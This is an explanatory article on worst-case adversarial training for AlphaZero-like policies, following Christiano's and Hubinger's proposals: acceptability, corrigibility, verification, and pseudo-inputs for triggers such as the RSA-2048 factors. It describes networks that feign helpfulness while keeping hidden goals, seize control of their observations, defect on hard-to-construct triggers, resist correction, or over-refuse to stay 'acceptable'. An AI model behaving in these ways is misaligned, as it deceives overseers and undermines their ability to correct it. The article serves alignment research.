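# Worst-case training of reinforcement-learning policies and its effect on average performance

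## The proposal to add worst-case training to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. Developers use these methods for game-playing programs, robot controllers and the later stages of training language models. Standard methods aim for a high average reward, but a program can achieve that and still do something disastrous in a very rare situation. Worst-case training tries to remove such failures by searching for the situations where the program does worst and training it on them.

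In March 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed adding worst-case training to a system modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. He said the result would stay competitive with less careful designs only if the extra training did not interfere significantly with average-case performance, meaning performance on ordinary inputs. He did not prove that this condition holds.

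### Policies, returns and value functions

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setup as an agent interacting with an environment step by step. At step t, the environment is in state sₜ, the agent takes action aₜ, and a reward rₜ follows. The agent often sees only part of the state, such as the corridor ahead in a maze. The policy π is the function that maps what the agent observes to its next action. In current systems, it is usually a neural network.

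One run from start to finish, such as a single game, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come in it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 at the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, slightly more than the 0.84 for an agent that takes 17 steps. If γ were 0, the agent would maximize only the next reward.

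The value function Vπ(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows policy π from then on. Since Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. A program can therefore improve its value estimates from single steps, without waiting for the episode to end. A neural network usually computes these estimates, either as a separate network or as a second output of the policy network.

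Ordinary training aims to maximize a policy's expected return, which is its average return over the starting states, the randomness of the environment and any randomness in the policy, each weighted by how often it occurs. Worst-case return is the policy's lowest expected return under any permitted adversary or environment, however unlikely.

### Why a good average is weak evidence about disasters

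Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 on every ordinary input, but on one input in a million it fails disastrously and earns −1,000. Its average reward is 0.999999 × 1 − 0.000001 × 1,000, or about 0.999, so the disastrous failure lowers the average by about 0.1%.

A second policy never causes the disaster but is slightly clumsier, earning 0.998 in every case. Its average is lower, so training based only on the average will favor the policy that causes the disaster.

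Testing does not help much either. A developer who tries the first policy on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of hitting the disastrous one. The other 99% of the time, the measured average is exactly 1. The developer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the policy is then used in a product that makes a million decisions a day, the failure happens about once a day.

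DeepMind (2019) criticizes the usual practice of training on one set of data and testing on another because it measures average-case performance, not worst-case performance. For reinforcement learning in particular, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard evaluation is so inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures that it can create a false sense of safety.

Increasing the penalty for a disaster does not make the input that causes it appear more often in training. If the penalty is a million instead of a thousand, the true average drops from about 1 to about 0. But developers estimate that average from samples, and 99 out of 100 batches of 10,000 inputs still contain no disaster.

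"One in a million" is the bad input's frequency in the training data, and its frequency in use may be different. Someone who discovers the input can present it every time. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, raises the general problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. If developers only add a requirement of acceptable behaviour to the performance objective, they get an average-case assurance, which no longer holds once the inputs in use differ from those in training.

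### The adversarial training loop

The most direct remedy is adversarial training, which *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes as using an adversary to generate training examples so that worst-case performance improves. The adversary can be a person, a search program or another trained model. The loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy in the ordinary way until it performs well.
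2. Let the adversary search for inputs on which the policy does badly.
3. Add those inputs to the training data, with a penalty for the bad behaviour, and train again.
4. Send the adversary back to search against the new policy, and repeat until it stops finding failures or the budget runs out.

Repeating the search and retraining matters because a policy may learn to handle the exact input that the adversary found and still fail on a close variant. Retraining can also cause new failures on other inputs.

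The loop changes how often an input appears in training. Suppose the adversary finds the one-in-a-million input from the example above, and the developer makes it 1% of the training data. On this new mixture, the first policy averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9. The clumsier but safer policy still averages 0.998, so training now strongly favours it.

The same reweighting could interfere with ordinary performance. A network has a limited number of parameters and training steps, and the developer now uses some of both on inputs that almost never occur in ordinary use. If the repair generalises poorly, the policy may also act too cautiously or clumsily on ordinary inputs. Whether this happens in practice, and how badly, is an empirical question.

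A policy may still fail on some inputs even if the adversary finds no failures. Assurance about every possible input requires stronger tools, such as verification (a mathematical proof about the network) or searches over pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of inputs that nobody can construct during training.

### The system that Christiano wanted to make safe

In "An unaligned benchmark", Christiano describes a powerful system that developers might plausibly build if they paid no special attention to safety. He treats it as the benchmark that a safe design has to compete with. Most of the system's components come from AlphaZero.

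*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program in which a single neural network takes a board position and outputs move probabilities p, which are the policy, and a number v, which is the value function's estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a series of simulated games from the current position. At each branch, the search favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the policy rates as likely, and that have led to positions with high values. The program then chooses the move to play according to how often the search visited each option.

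The program trains the network on games it plays against itself, scoring each final result z as −1, 0 or +1. It adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − q·log p plus a small penalty on large weights, where q is the distribution over moves produced by the search. This moves the network's predicted result v towards the actual result and its move probabilities p towards q. A better network improves the search, which in turn produces better targets for the network.

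Within 24 hours of starting from random play, AlphaZero played all three games at a superhuman level. In a 100-game chess match, it lost no games to Stockfish, then a world-champion program. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute this result to the network, which focuses the search on the most promising lines.

Chess has known rules and a clear winner. The wider world supplies neither, so Christiano's benchmark has to learn substitutes. It trains three things in parallel:

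- **A generative model**, which predicts what the agent will observe next, given its past observations and actions. It stands in for the rules of the game. Christiano has it learn by maximising the probability of the sequences that actually occurred, and he remarks that this is not really a good way to train it, though nothing in his argument hangs on that.
- **A reward function**, which stands in for the final score. People look at sequences of actions and predicted observations and rate them, and a network learns to predict their ratings. They see the sequences that look most promising to the system, so their effort goes to the plans that it is likeliest to pick.
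- **A policy and value function**, trained in roughly the AlphaZero manner. The search uses the generative model to imagine what would happen and the reward function to score it.

After training, the system chooses its actions by combining the policy and value function with tree search. Christiano thinks that with very powerful networks, such a system could decisively outcompete people, because it could search for long sequences of actions that people would rate highly.

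He sees two problems with it. The first is the objective. The system searches for sequences of actions and observations that *look* good to human raters, and for a capable enough search, controlling what the sensors show may be easier than bringing about good results. Worst-case training doesn't fix this, because a policy could faithfully pursue the flawed objective on every input. The second problem, which worst-case training is meant to address, is that the networks may have learned something other than the objective.

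### How a network with the wrong goal can pass its training

Suppose a program learns to solve mazes, and the exit in every training maze is a green door. One network might learn to head for exits and another to head for green doors. Both would behave identically in training and earn the same rewards, so nothing in the data favours the first over the second. They differ only in a maze where the green door leads somewhere else, and there the second network will navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

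Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The learned program competently pursues an unintended goal, which gave good results in training but gives bad ones in a new situation. They stress that this can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly.

Christiano expects something similar in his benchmark, on a larger scale. The policy and value function encode nothing early in training, then pick up a complicated collection of rules of thumb that correlate with good ratings. What people want is also complicated, so pursuing those rules of thumb may well be easier for a network than representing human wishes exactly. He cites evolution as a precedent, because natural selection acted on reproductive fitness and humans ended up with a rich set of other goals.

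More training improves the match between behaviour and ratings. The network may come to have the goals that people intended, or it may keep different goals and learn that appearing helpful advances them. Christiano expects some of both. The second kind of network performs well as long as appearing helpful serves its goals, and it may stop when circumstances change. Since many copies of one system would share the fault, they could all fail at about the same time.

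The learned reward function has a related weakness. It may be accurate on all its training inputs and still assign a very high score to a bad outcome that was not among them. To reach the strangest of these inputs, the agent needs a good deal of control over its own observations, and so over its surroundings. The errors it can exploit will therefore tend to occur in situations where it has taken such control.

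Judging how seriously to take all this for AlphaZero-like systems involves less guesswork now than it did in 2018. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that superhuman systems of AlphaZero's type were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and it warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average-case ability. Losing a board game is very different from pursuing one's own ends, but the finding does show that a system can be superhuman on average and still have glaring failures.

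### The changes and their conditions

Christiano would keep the overall design and change how its parts learn. An amplified person would replace the unaided one as evaluator. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of AI models so that together they can judge things the person could not judge alone. The developer would also train the policy and value function for the worst case, using adversarial training and any other techniques that work, with the amplified evaluator deciding what counts as a failure. Christiano thought this had a chance of producing a system that was nearly as good as the benchmark and would do nothing terrible.

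The new system keeps up with the benchmark if three conditions hold:

- Amplification makes the evaluator capable enough to keep up with the networks that it judges.
- Worst-case training does not interfere significantly with average-case performance.
- The changes do not add too much overhead in computation, data or human effort.

Safety has three more requirements, which all depend on a notion of "bad" behaviour that Christiano had not yet defined. His leading candidate was incorrigible behaviour, which roughly means resisting human correction. All other behaviour, including honest mistakes and inaction, would count as acceptable.

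- The amplified evaluator does not itself behave badly, and it can recognise bad behaviour in the networks.
- Worst-case training leaves no input on which the policy or the value function behaves badly.
- If none of the parts behaves badly, the whole system does nothing terrible, even with a powerful search running on top of them.

A month before the post appeared, Christiano had described the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons why aligning AI built with current methods might be impossible. He also said he had found no convincing deal-breaker.

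The value function is on the list because the policy only proposes actions. The system chooses among them by search, and the search favors actions that lead to states the value function rates highly. Suppose the policy has learned to give a disastrous action a probability of only 1%. If the value function wrongly rates the resulting state as excellent, then once the search has tried the action a few times, it will return to it repeatedly. The final choice depends on the number of visits, so the system will choose the disastrous action despite the low probability the policy gave it.

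The search makes such errors more dangerous than if the system met them by chance. It favors states with high estimated values, so among the states that the value function misjudges, it tends to select the overrated ones. In effect, the search in every system of this design acts as an adversary to the system's own value function. The errors then spread through training, because the policy learns to imitate what the search selects and the value function learns to predict what the search estimates. A fault in the value function can therefore undo a repair to the policy in the next round of training.

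### Staying close to the unsafe rival

Safety is easy to achieve on its own. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano points out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, and that what matters is how much one gives up for safety. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, rejects the "do nothing" proposal on the same grounds, because it causes no catastrophe but leaves the world as exposed to everyone else's systems as before.

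Christiano's main argument is that if safe systems are noticeably worse than unsafe ones, the most capable systems will by default belong to whoever accepts the most risk. Governments could in principle require everyone to accept the loss in performance, but a country that did so alone might fall behind a less cautious one, and the larger the loss, the harder it becomes to get agreement. He grants that society will accept some loss, but his own standard is that the share of resources devoted to alignment should shrink towards zero as systems become more powerful.

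His second argument is about self-deception. It is fairly easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive at all, but very hard to tell how far behind an uncompetitive one will fall, so a researcher who settles for "probably not too costly" is likely to be too optimistic.

Even if both arguments are right, the bar may be too high for some uses. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, suggests in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the example is suggestive at best. But a system doing alignment research inside a laboratory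 has no customers to lose, and Leike says that a tenfold or even hundredfold cost might be tolerable there, depending on how much work the system has to do. What counts as "significantly" in Christiano's second condition therefore depends on the competition a system faces.

That condition concerns interference, which is the loss of average-case performance that worst-case training causes. It is separate from the condition about overhead, which is the extra computation, data or model size that the training needs. In the earlier example, replacing the risky policy with the clumsier one lowers the average from about 0.999 to 0.998, and that 0.1% is interference. If finding and repairing the failure also doubles the computation the developer uses, the added computation is overhead. Either can be large when the other is small or absent.

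Other writers make nearly the same distinction. Hubinger separates performance competitiveness, which is how useful the finished system is, from training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could do the training without losing that lead. Leike distinguishes performance taxes, development taxes such as computation and researchers' time, and delays before release.

Leike also proposes converting the safer model's loss in performance into the extra computation it would need at test time to match its rival. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one every time, the tax is 100%. The conversion is useful for comparing methods, but it works only where more computation restores performance. A slightly less accurate policy can often make up the difference by searching longer. But if worst-case training has ruled out the best action in some ordinary situation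 because it resembles a dangerous one, the policy may never propose that action, however long it searches.

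## Which behaviour the policy must never show

Worst-case training can aim for a high worst-case return, where the policy does well on every permitted input. It can also aim just for acceptable behaviour, where the policy never commits any of a defined class of very bad acts, however poorly it performs otherwise. Research on robust reinforcement learning mostly pursues a high worst-case return. Christiano's proposal needs only acceptable behaviour, which is probably much easier to achieve.

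When a chess program is in a lost position, no policy can beat a perfect opponent, so training cannot produce a good return from there. Any policy can still refrain from breaking into the opponent's computer. A policy that never moves loses every game on time and so gets the lowest possible return, but it still behaves acceptably.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes an experiment with a rule of this sort. A language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and had to write one more without introducing a new injury. The injury stood in for catastrophic behaviour by some future system. A dull or ungrammatical sentence would be bad writing but would not break the rule.

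### Malign and benign failures

Christiano divides failures into benign and malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly in a situation it can't handle. It may act erratically, or an attacker may exploit the weakness. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. A maze-solving program that walks into walls when the lighting changes has failed benignly. A program that navigates skilfully to the green door instead of the exit shows the malign pattern, although in a maze it does no harm.

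Whether a failure is benign depends on the kind of failure, not the size of the damage, so a benign failure can still kill people if the confused system is running a power station. The similar term "malignant failure" does concern size, and *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book, defines it as a failure that involves human extinction.

Christiano cares mainly about malign failures because they systematically push the world towards whatever goals the AI systems have and away from what people want. He compares benign failures to security holes, which create opportunities for damage without favouring any particular outcome. Like human incompetence, benign failures become an existential risk only where the stakes are already high.

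He also thinks developers have a better chance of eliminating malign failures than benign ones. No system can handle every new situation well, so he considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Where people can tolerate a small share of errors, developers can keep training the system on the inputs it receives. This doesn't work if one of the errors is to dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it.

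A malign failure also requires skill. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, can build skill only in parts of the network that do something during training. Competent bad behaviour must therefore rely on parts that also run in training, under other conditions, and an examiner can inspect those parts. Christiano warns that this argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

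Finding such behaviour by experiment is harder. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the most fundamental problem as getting AIs to reject catastrophically dangerous "rogue options" when nobody can safely test directly whether they will. A test that gave an AI a real chance to take over could itself cause a disaster.

### The two conditions on acceptability

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger reports two conditions that Christiano places on any definition of acceptable behaviour. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, "we can be happy". Second, requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard problem much harder.

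These conditions conflict, because forbidding more acts makes the policy safer but harder to train. If the developer allows only the best action, the policy must be competent in every situation. Forbidding nothing leaves the one-in-a-million disaster possible.

Forbidding only unacceptable acts is arguably enough, because rare mistakes that are acceptable barely lower the average reward. Suppose that no acceptable act lowers the reward by more than 10 units. A mistake that happens on one ordinary input in 100,000 then lowers the average by at most 0.0001, which most people would accept. An attacker can still force the loss repeatedly by presenting the same input every time, so the definition has to forbid any act that would be intolerable if repeated. The argument can also fail if the reward doesn't measure what people want, or if the value of a policy isn't the sum of the values of its separate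 decisions.

How much average performance a policy loses by always behaving acceptably depends on what the definition forbids. If it forbids only certain actions and never a failure to act, doing nothing is an acceptable response to every input. A developer could in principle take any capable policy and make it do nothing wherever it would have done something forbidden. If the risky policy in the earlier example does nothing on its one disastrous input and earns 0 there, its average rises from about 0.999 to 0.999999.

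In this example, therefore, a policy that is both acceptable and good exists, but training may not find it. A network that can't identify the dangerous input exactly may also do nothing on inputs that resemble it. If it does nothing on 5% of ordinary inputs, its average falls to about 0.95.

Forbidding outcomes instead of acts would create a worse problem. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who described goal misgeneralisation, pointed out that if the environment can do anything, it can produce a forbidden outcome whatever the agent does, so no policy would be acceptable. He concluded that the definition must either limit what the environment can do or take the agent's actions into account.

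Christiano's 2016 account already defines catastrophes by the agent's actions. An episode counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and people could fairly expect it to handle the observations it received. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. If the car is driving carefully and another driver rams it, its policy has done nothing unacceptable.

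Forbidding acts also lets the developer leave a wide safety margin. Christiano hopes for a system that is very conservative about anything irreversibly destructive but still does its job. This can work only if keeping the margin doesn't make the task much harder and training can find networks that both keep the margin and do the task.

Some properties are easier to require than others. An untrained network already has the easiest ones, and a small change to a trained network may be enough to restore them. Never making a skilled attempt to sabotage training is a plausible example, since an untrained network produces noise. Always giving the right answer is harder to require, because an untrained network doesn't do that.

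### Corrigibility, non-deception and myopia

Hubinger names three properties that a definition of acceptability might include:

- **Corrigibility** means that the policy doesn't resist when people try to correct it, retrain it or switch it off.
- **Non-deception** means that it doesn't try to make people believe things it has reason to think are false.
- **Myopia** means that it chooses actions for their short-term results, usually within the current step or episode, and doesn't give up reward now to gain influence later.

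A policy that does nothing is non-deceptive, corrigible and myopic, so all three properties meet the requirement that inaction be acceptable. None of them is enough to prevent harm on its own. A non-deceptive policy could do harm openly, and a corrigible one could do harm before anyone thought to stop it. A myopic policy has no reason to behave well in training to gain freedom later, but it might still do something terrible for an immediate reward.

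They also differ in how easily an evaluator can check them. An evaluator can see a policy disable an off switch. Myopia is harder to check because it concerns the policy's reason for acting, and a policy that helps people because it earns reward today may look exactly like one that helps them to gain their trust. Deception falls in between, because the evaluator can see that a statement is false but must also judge whether the policy had reason to know that.

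Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's approach, doubts that corrigibility is easy to achieve. He thinks that deferring to others is unnatural for a capable mind. He compares a deferential mind to a superintelligence that permanently believes 51 is a prime number but reasons well about everything else. Such a mind could exist, but most of what it learned would conflict with the belief, and training on human-labelled examples would be very unlikely to produce it. If Yudkowsky is right, corrigibility becomes harder to maintain as systems become more capable, and Christiano's leading candidate does not meet his own criterion.

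Yudkowsky also expects trained networks to make strange errors on inputs that look ordinary, as image classifiers do. Christiano replied that many different networks never choose actions well designed to break the training process. Training only has to stay among these networks, so he isn't asking a network to trace a complicated boundary exactly. This reply works better against the worry about strange errors than against the worry about deference, where Yudkowsky argues that growing ability will itself push networks out of that group.

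### Cases that strain the definition

A policy that refuses every request passes the acceptability test but fails the average-reward requirement, so the two requirements together rule it out. They are less likely to rule out a policy that refuses only the hardest or most suspicious 5% of requests, since its average reward may still be fairly high. Researchers have measured this kind of over-refusal in language models.

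"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. In a fast-moving car, leaving the controls alone is dangerous, and the safe default is to brake and pull over. A program that ignores an instruction to stop a process it started has, in one sense, done nothing, but it has also resisted correction. The developer therefore has to name a specific fallback action and check that it is harmless.

In an emergency, the policy may have no harmless fallback. Suppose a policy runs the cooling system of a chemical plant, a pump fails, and the plant will explode unless the policy opens a valve. If inaction always counts as acceptable, the policy can let the plant explode and still meet the requirement. If the developer makes inaction unacceptable in emergencies, the policy has to recognise every emergency and respond correctly, which is close to requiring competence in every situation. Christiano's approach suits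 systems with some other safeguard, such as an operator or an automatic valve.

In a 2018 online discussion of Christiano's research programme, a commenter raised a similar worry about much larger tasks. An AI that helps to prevent nuclear war can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a small, separate part of its job, because all its reasoning affects whether the catastrophe happens. Developers could split the work into many small decisions and let several copies vote on each, which would protect against independent errors but not against a fault that all the copies share.

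Harm can also build up from acts that are harmless one at a time. Suppose a policy controls a town's water supply and draws more than the rain replaces, so that the reservoir loses 0.1% of its capacity each day. No single day's pumping is a disaster, but a full reservoir would be empty after 1,000 days. Judging whole episodes helps only if the episodes are long enough to show the trend, and people can't review a three-year episode before every training update. Hubinger considers a standard under which a system fails only after a set number of unacceptable acts, in a row or in total. That wouldn't catch the pumping either, unless the evaluator recognised each day's excess as unacceptable.

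When harm develops slowly, correcting the policy during use may work better than banning the behaviour. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes this kind of argument for systems trained by having two AIs debate the right answer. It accepts some bad outputs, provided that continued training keeps the error rate below a limit and that errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. In the water example, an engineer who checks the reservoir every month has plenty of time to retrain the policy.

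Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a world in which measures of performance gradually become misleading. Police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by doing good work and eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. More training on the number of complaints would make this worse. The policy can appear to meet both of Christiano's requirements, good average performance and no catastrophic behaviour, because the average reward keeps rising and no single act need look catastrophic, even as people become worse off.

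A small error in a model of human preferences can cause a malign failure. Suppose the model rates plans correctly except for one worthless plan in a million, which it rates above every good plan. A search over 100 plans has a one-in-10,000 chance of including such a plan, but a search over 10 million will almost certainly include one and choose it. The system then skillfully pursues an unintended goal, even though the preference model only made an error. Christiano acknowledges that in such cases incompetence systematically works against human values.

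*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that gaps of this kind are unavoidable, because limited models, data and optimisation always leave some deviation from the intended objective, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful. Christiano proposes aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour, so that people can stop a system that is wrong about their preferences. He described the hope that this would separate malign from benign failures more sharply as "highly speculative".

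### Decisions whose value depends on one another

A commenter in the 2018 discussion argued that meeting both of Christiano's requirements would not be enough for good performance. The commenter represented the requirements as average performance minus the worst catastrophe on any input. That average combines separate scores for each decision, but the value of a decision often depends on what the policy does elsewhere.

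In one of the commenter's examples, copies of an AI must meet at the same place. Suppose there are two copies and two equally good places, north and south. If an evaluator judges each choice separately, a policy that always goes north gets the same score as one that picks at random, and neither ever does anything catastrophic. But copies that always go north meet every time, while copies that pick at random meet half the time.

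A similar problem arises in programming. If a policy writes a 1,000-character program and gets each character right with independent probability 0.999, its average accuracy per character is 99.9%, but the whole program is correct only about 37% of the time. The first wrong character may ruin the program, after which further errors make it no worse.

Developers could give more weight to decisions that are predictably important. The commenter said this might be easy, but noted that the policy's earlier actions affect what it observes, which complicates the weighting. Scoring whole episodes would solve the programming example if each episode covered a complete program. But people can judge only fairly short episodes, so the same problem arises when one episode's value depends on others.

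Christiano replied that the easiest approach is to score each decision by its marginal impact, meaning how much it adds given everything else the system does. This handles the meeting example, because if one copy is going north, the other gets credit only for going north too. He conceded that this scoring can leave training stuck. If a prize requires three correct steps and the policy currently gets none right, correcting any single step adds nothing and so earns no credit. He would leave this problem to the evaluator, who can reward the first correct step, expecting the trained system to get the others right eventually.

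Christiano also said that the ban on catastrophes is meant to stop the weights on important decisions from growing too large, not to fix the problem of interdependent decisions. If one decision in a billion matters a trillion times as much as each of the others, the average depends almost entirely on a case that training will probably never sample. Forbidding the catastrophic act removes much of that difference in importance, though he accepted that it can't always do so.

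Christiano argued more broadly that every decision-maker faces similar difficulties, so the objection matters only if an unsafe rival handles them better. Such a rival might be a network that has learned to plan far ahead to pursue an arbitrary goal. He thought his system could compete with it if and only if the evaluators could draw on the same knowledge the rival used to plan.

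## What a guarantee over all inputs requires

To guarantee that no input makes the policy behave unacceptably, a developer has to prove a property of the network, understand how the network works, or set a test so demanding that any policy that passes must be safe. A more demanding test rules out more policies, including some that are harmless and perform well, so a stronger guarantee can lower average-case performance.

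### Why a failed search proves little

In February 2018, Christiano imagined an adversary that needs 2ᴺ seconds to find a policy's Nth failure. The first failure then takes 2 seconds to find, the tenth about 17 minutes and the thirtieth 34 years. One computer finds the first 15 failures in a day, and a thousand computers working together find the first 25. Suppose the developer repairs all 25 and releases a million copies of the policy. If each copy meets new situations as quickly as one of those computers did, the copies will run into ten more failures on the first day. Christiano concluded that because the world is far more complex than any training procedure, policies used in it will inevitably show kinds of failure that developers can't find.

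*How long must I test?* summarises a 2020 paper that reports a similar pattern in software testing, where the number of random inputs needed to find each further bug rises exponentially.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* compares several ways of finding crashes and falls in reinforcement-learning agents trained to drive a simulated car or control a simulated humanoid body. One adversary replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It found no failures in six of the ten agents (all five driving agents and one of the five humanoid agents), but a better adversary found failures in all ten. The agents had probably learned to handle the situations in which they had failed during training, but not every other situation.

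### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

Christiano discussed three techniques and expected that developers would need to combine them. The main difficulty with adversarial training is that the adversary misses failures. To help it find them, he suggested letting it read the policy's internal workings, get help from other AI models, or work with simplified inputs that are easier to fake. It could also alter some of the policy's internal calculations, but only within limits, because an adversary with full control could make any policy do anything.

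Verification aims to prove mathematically that a policy responds harmlessly to every possible input. Listing every input with its harmless response would be a proof, but for a policy that reads 300 on–off sensors the list would have about 10⁹⁰ entries. Verification instead uses a shorter argument that covers many inputs at once, for instance by calculating the range of values that part of a network can produce. Suppose that part computes 2x − y, where x and y are sensor readings between 0 and 1. The result must lie between −1 and 2, so if the policy opens a valve only when the result is above 3, we know without testing any inputs that it will never open the valve.

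In large networks, these ranges become too loose to be useful. Suppose two parts of a network each pass on the reading x, and a later part subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges treats the two numbers as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the method can't rule anything out.

The developer also has to state mathematically what the policy must not do, and nobody knows how to do that for a property like corrigibility. Christiano suggested using a trusted model of the human overseer as the specification. The model can be slow because the developer needs it only during training. He didn't think this or his other suggestions would be enough alone. A commenter on his post considered the lack of a specification a deal-breaker unless other techniques could make up for it.

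Transparency means examining how the network reaches its decisions. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. In every test, the humans faithfully solve the problems they are given. If the aliens could read minds, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at their first chance to escape.

If developers repeatedly train against the faults they see, they may remove the faults they can recognise and leave the rest. Christiano would train against faults found with transparency tools only if he had great confidence in the tools. He thought that a developer without that confidence who sees a potential catastrophe inside a network should treat it as a near miss and rethink the project.

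### When nobody can construct the bad input

An adversary can fully understand a policy and still be unable to find some of its bad inputs. For example, a policy might fail only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. The policy can easily check proposed factors by multiplying them, but finding them is hard, and nobody has published them.

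Christiano imagined a policy that behaves well unless its input contains those factors. An adversary could find this rule in the network and still be unable to write an input that triggers it. If someone publishes the factors years later, the policy may well come across them and start behaving badly.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger points out that the same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. The adversary may not know whether a suitable input exists. Hubinger's example is an input containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and when he wrote, nobody knew whether such a proof existed.

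Christiano's remedy is to let the adversary describe a bad input instead of producing one. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is such a description, or pseudo-input. In Hubinger's version of relaxed adversarial training, one round has four steps:

1. The adversary studies the policy M and proposes a pseudo-input α on which it expects M to behave unacceptably.
2. An overseer estimates how likely it is that an input met in use will fit the description α.
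3. The overseer estimates how likely M is to behave unacceptably on an input that does fit.
4. Training adjusts M to reduce the product of these two estimates, which is the unacceptability penalty.

In symbols, for an input x drawn from those that M will meet in use:

penalty = P(x fits α) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α)

If the overseer thinks that one input in a billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that the policy would almost certainly misbehave on such an input, the penalty is about 10⁻⁹. Ordinary adversarial training would have found no failure and so applied no penalty. The developer still has to give this penalty a very large weight, or the ordinary reward will dominate it.

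The penalty can also understate the danger. If a policy has a thousand separate triggers, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the total risk is about 10⁻⁶, but the penalty reflects this total only if the adversary covers all the triggers in one description.

Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the policy itself, so if the policy goes wrong, the overseer may too. He suggests using an earlier version that the developer already trusts. If oversight would start to fail after, say, 100 training steps, the trusted version can check the versions in between, find where unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and restart training from just before that point.

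### How a stricter test can reduce performance

Christiano wanted pseudo-inputs to meet two conditions. If the policy would behave unacceptably on any of them, the adversary should be able to find such a case easily. It should also be easy enough for a policy to behave acceptably on all of them. Allowing the adversary a wider range of descriptions makes the search easier but the test harder to pass.

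At the extreme, the adversary could propose "an input that makes the policy want to kill everyone". No policy can pass this test, because the input is defined as one that makes the policy fail. Christiano would therefore let the adversary describe what an input contains but not how it affects the policy.

Less extreme descriptions can also cause problems. Suppose a policy manages a company's records and deletes a customer's file when it receives a request with that customer's digital signature. The adversary can't forge signatures, so ordinary adversarial training never tests this behaviour. With pseudo-inputs, the adversary can propose "validly signed requests from every customer at once", and the policy would delete every customer's file. If the overseer counts that as unacceptable, training may cause interference by making the policy hesitate over the genuine requests that customers send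 every day.

Letting the adversary alter the policy's internal calculations carries a similar risk. A policy that guards a bank may need to predict what a thief would do. If the adversary feeds that prediction into the part of the network that chooses actions, the policy robs the bank. Training the policy to resist this could make it worse at predicting what thieves would do.

Verification, which Christiano described as a way of giving the adversary more kinds of attack, has the same problem. In the example with ranges, the adversary can in effect set x to 1 in one part of the network and to 0 in another. A policy that relies on x having the same value in both parts then fails the test, although no real input could make it misbehave. Training has to replace it with a network that is easier to verify but may perform worse.

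Hubinger's penalty reduces the problem by weighting each description by its probability. A situation that can't occur has a probability near zero, so the policy doesn't have to handle it. But the overseer has to judge how likely very strange situations are and how the policy would act in them. If the overseer can't tell, it should remain uncertain, so a policy it can't understand will fail the test even if the policy is harmless.

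Hubinger thinks the hardest condition to meet is that there must be a competitive policy that is not too hard to find and that the overseer can verify is acceptable. The best-performing policies may be too opaque to check, so a developer could lose performance even if good behaviour does not itself reduce it.

Another way to make the test passable is to let the policy decline to act. MIT lecture notes describe a 2020 defence by Goldwasser and colleagues in which the adversary may choose any input and the system must either classify it correctly or abstain. This resembles Christiano's rule that inaction is acceptable, and it lowers average performance in the same way.

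### What a long clean record shows

A developer could instead rely on the policy's record in training. Hubinger calculates the chance that a policy will fail at least once in m steps of use if it behaved acceptably on all n steps of training, assuming that every step is an independent draw from the same distribution.

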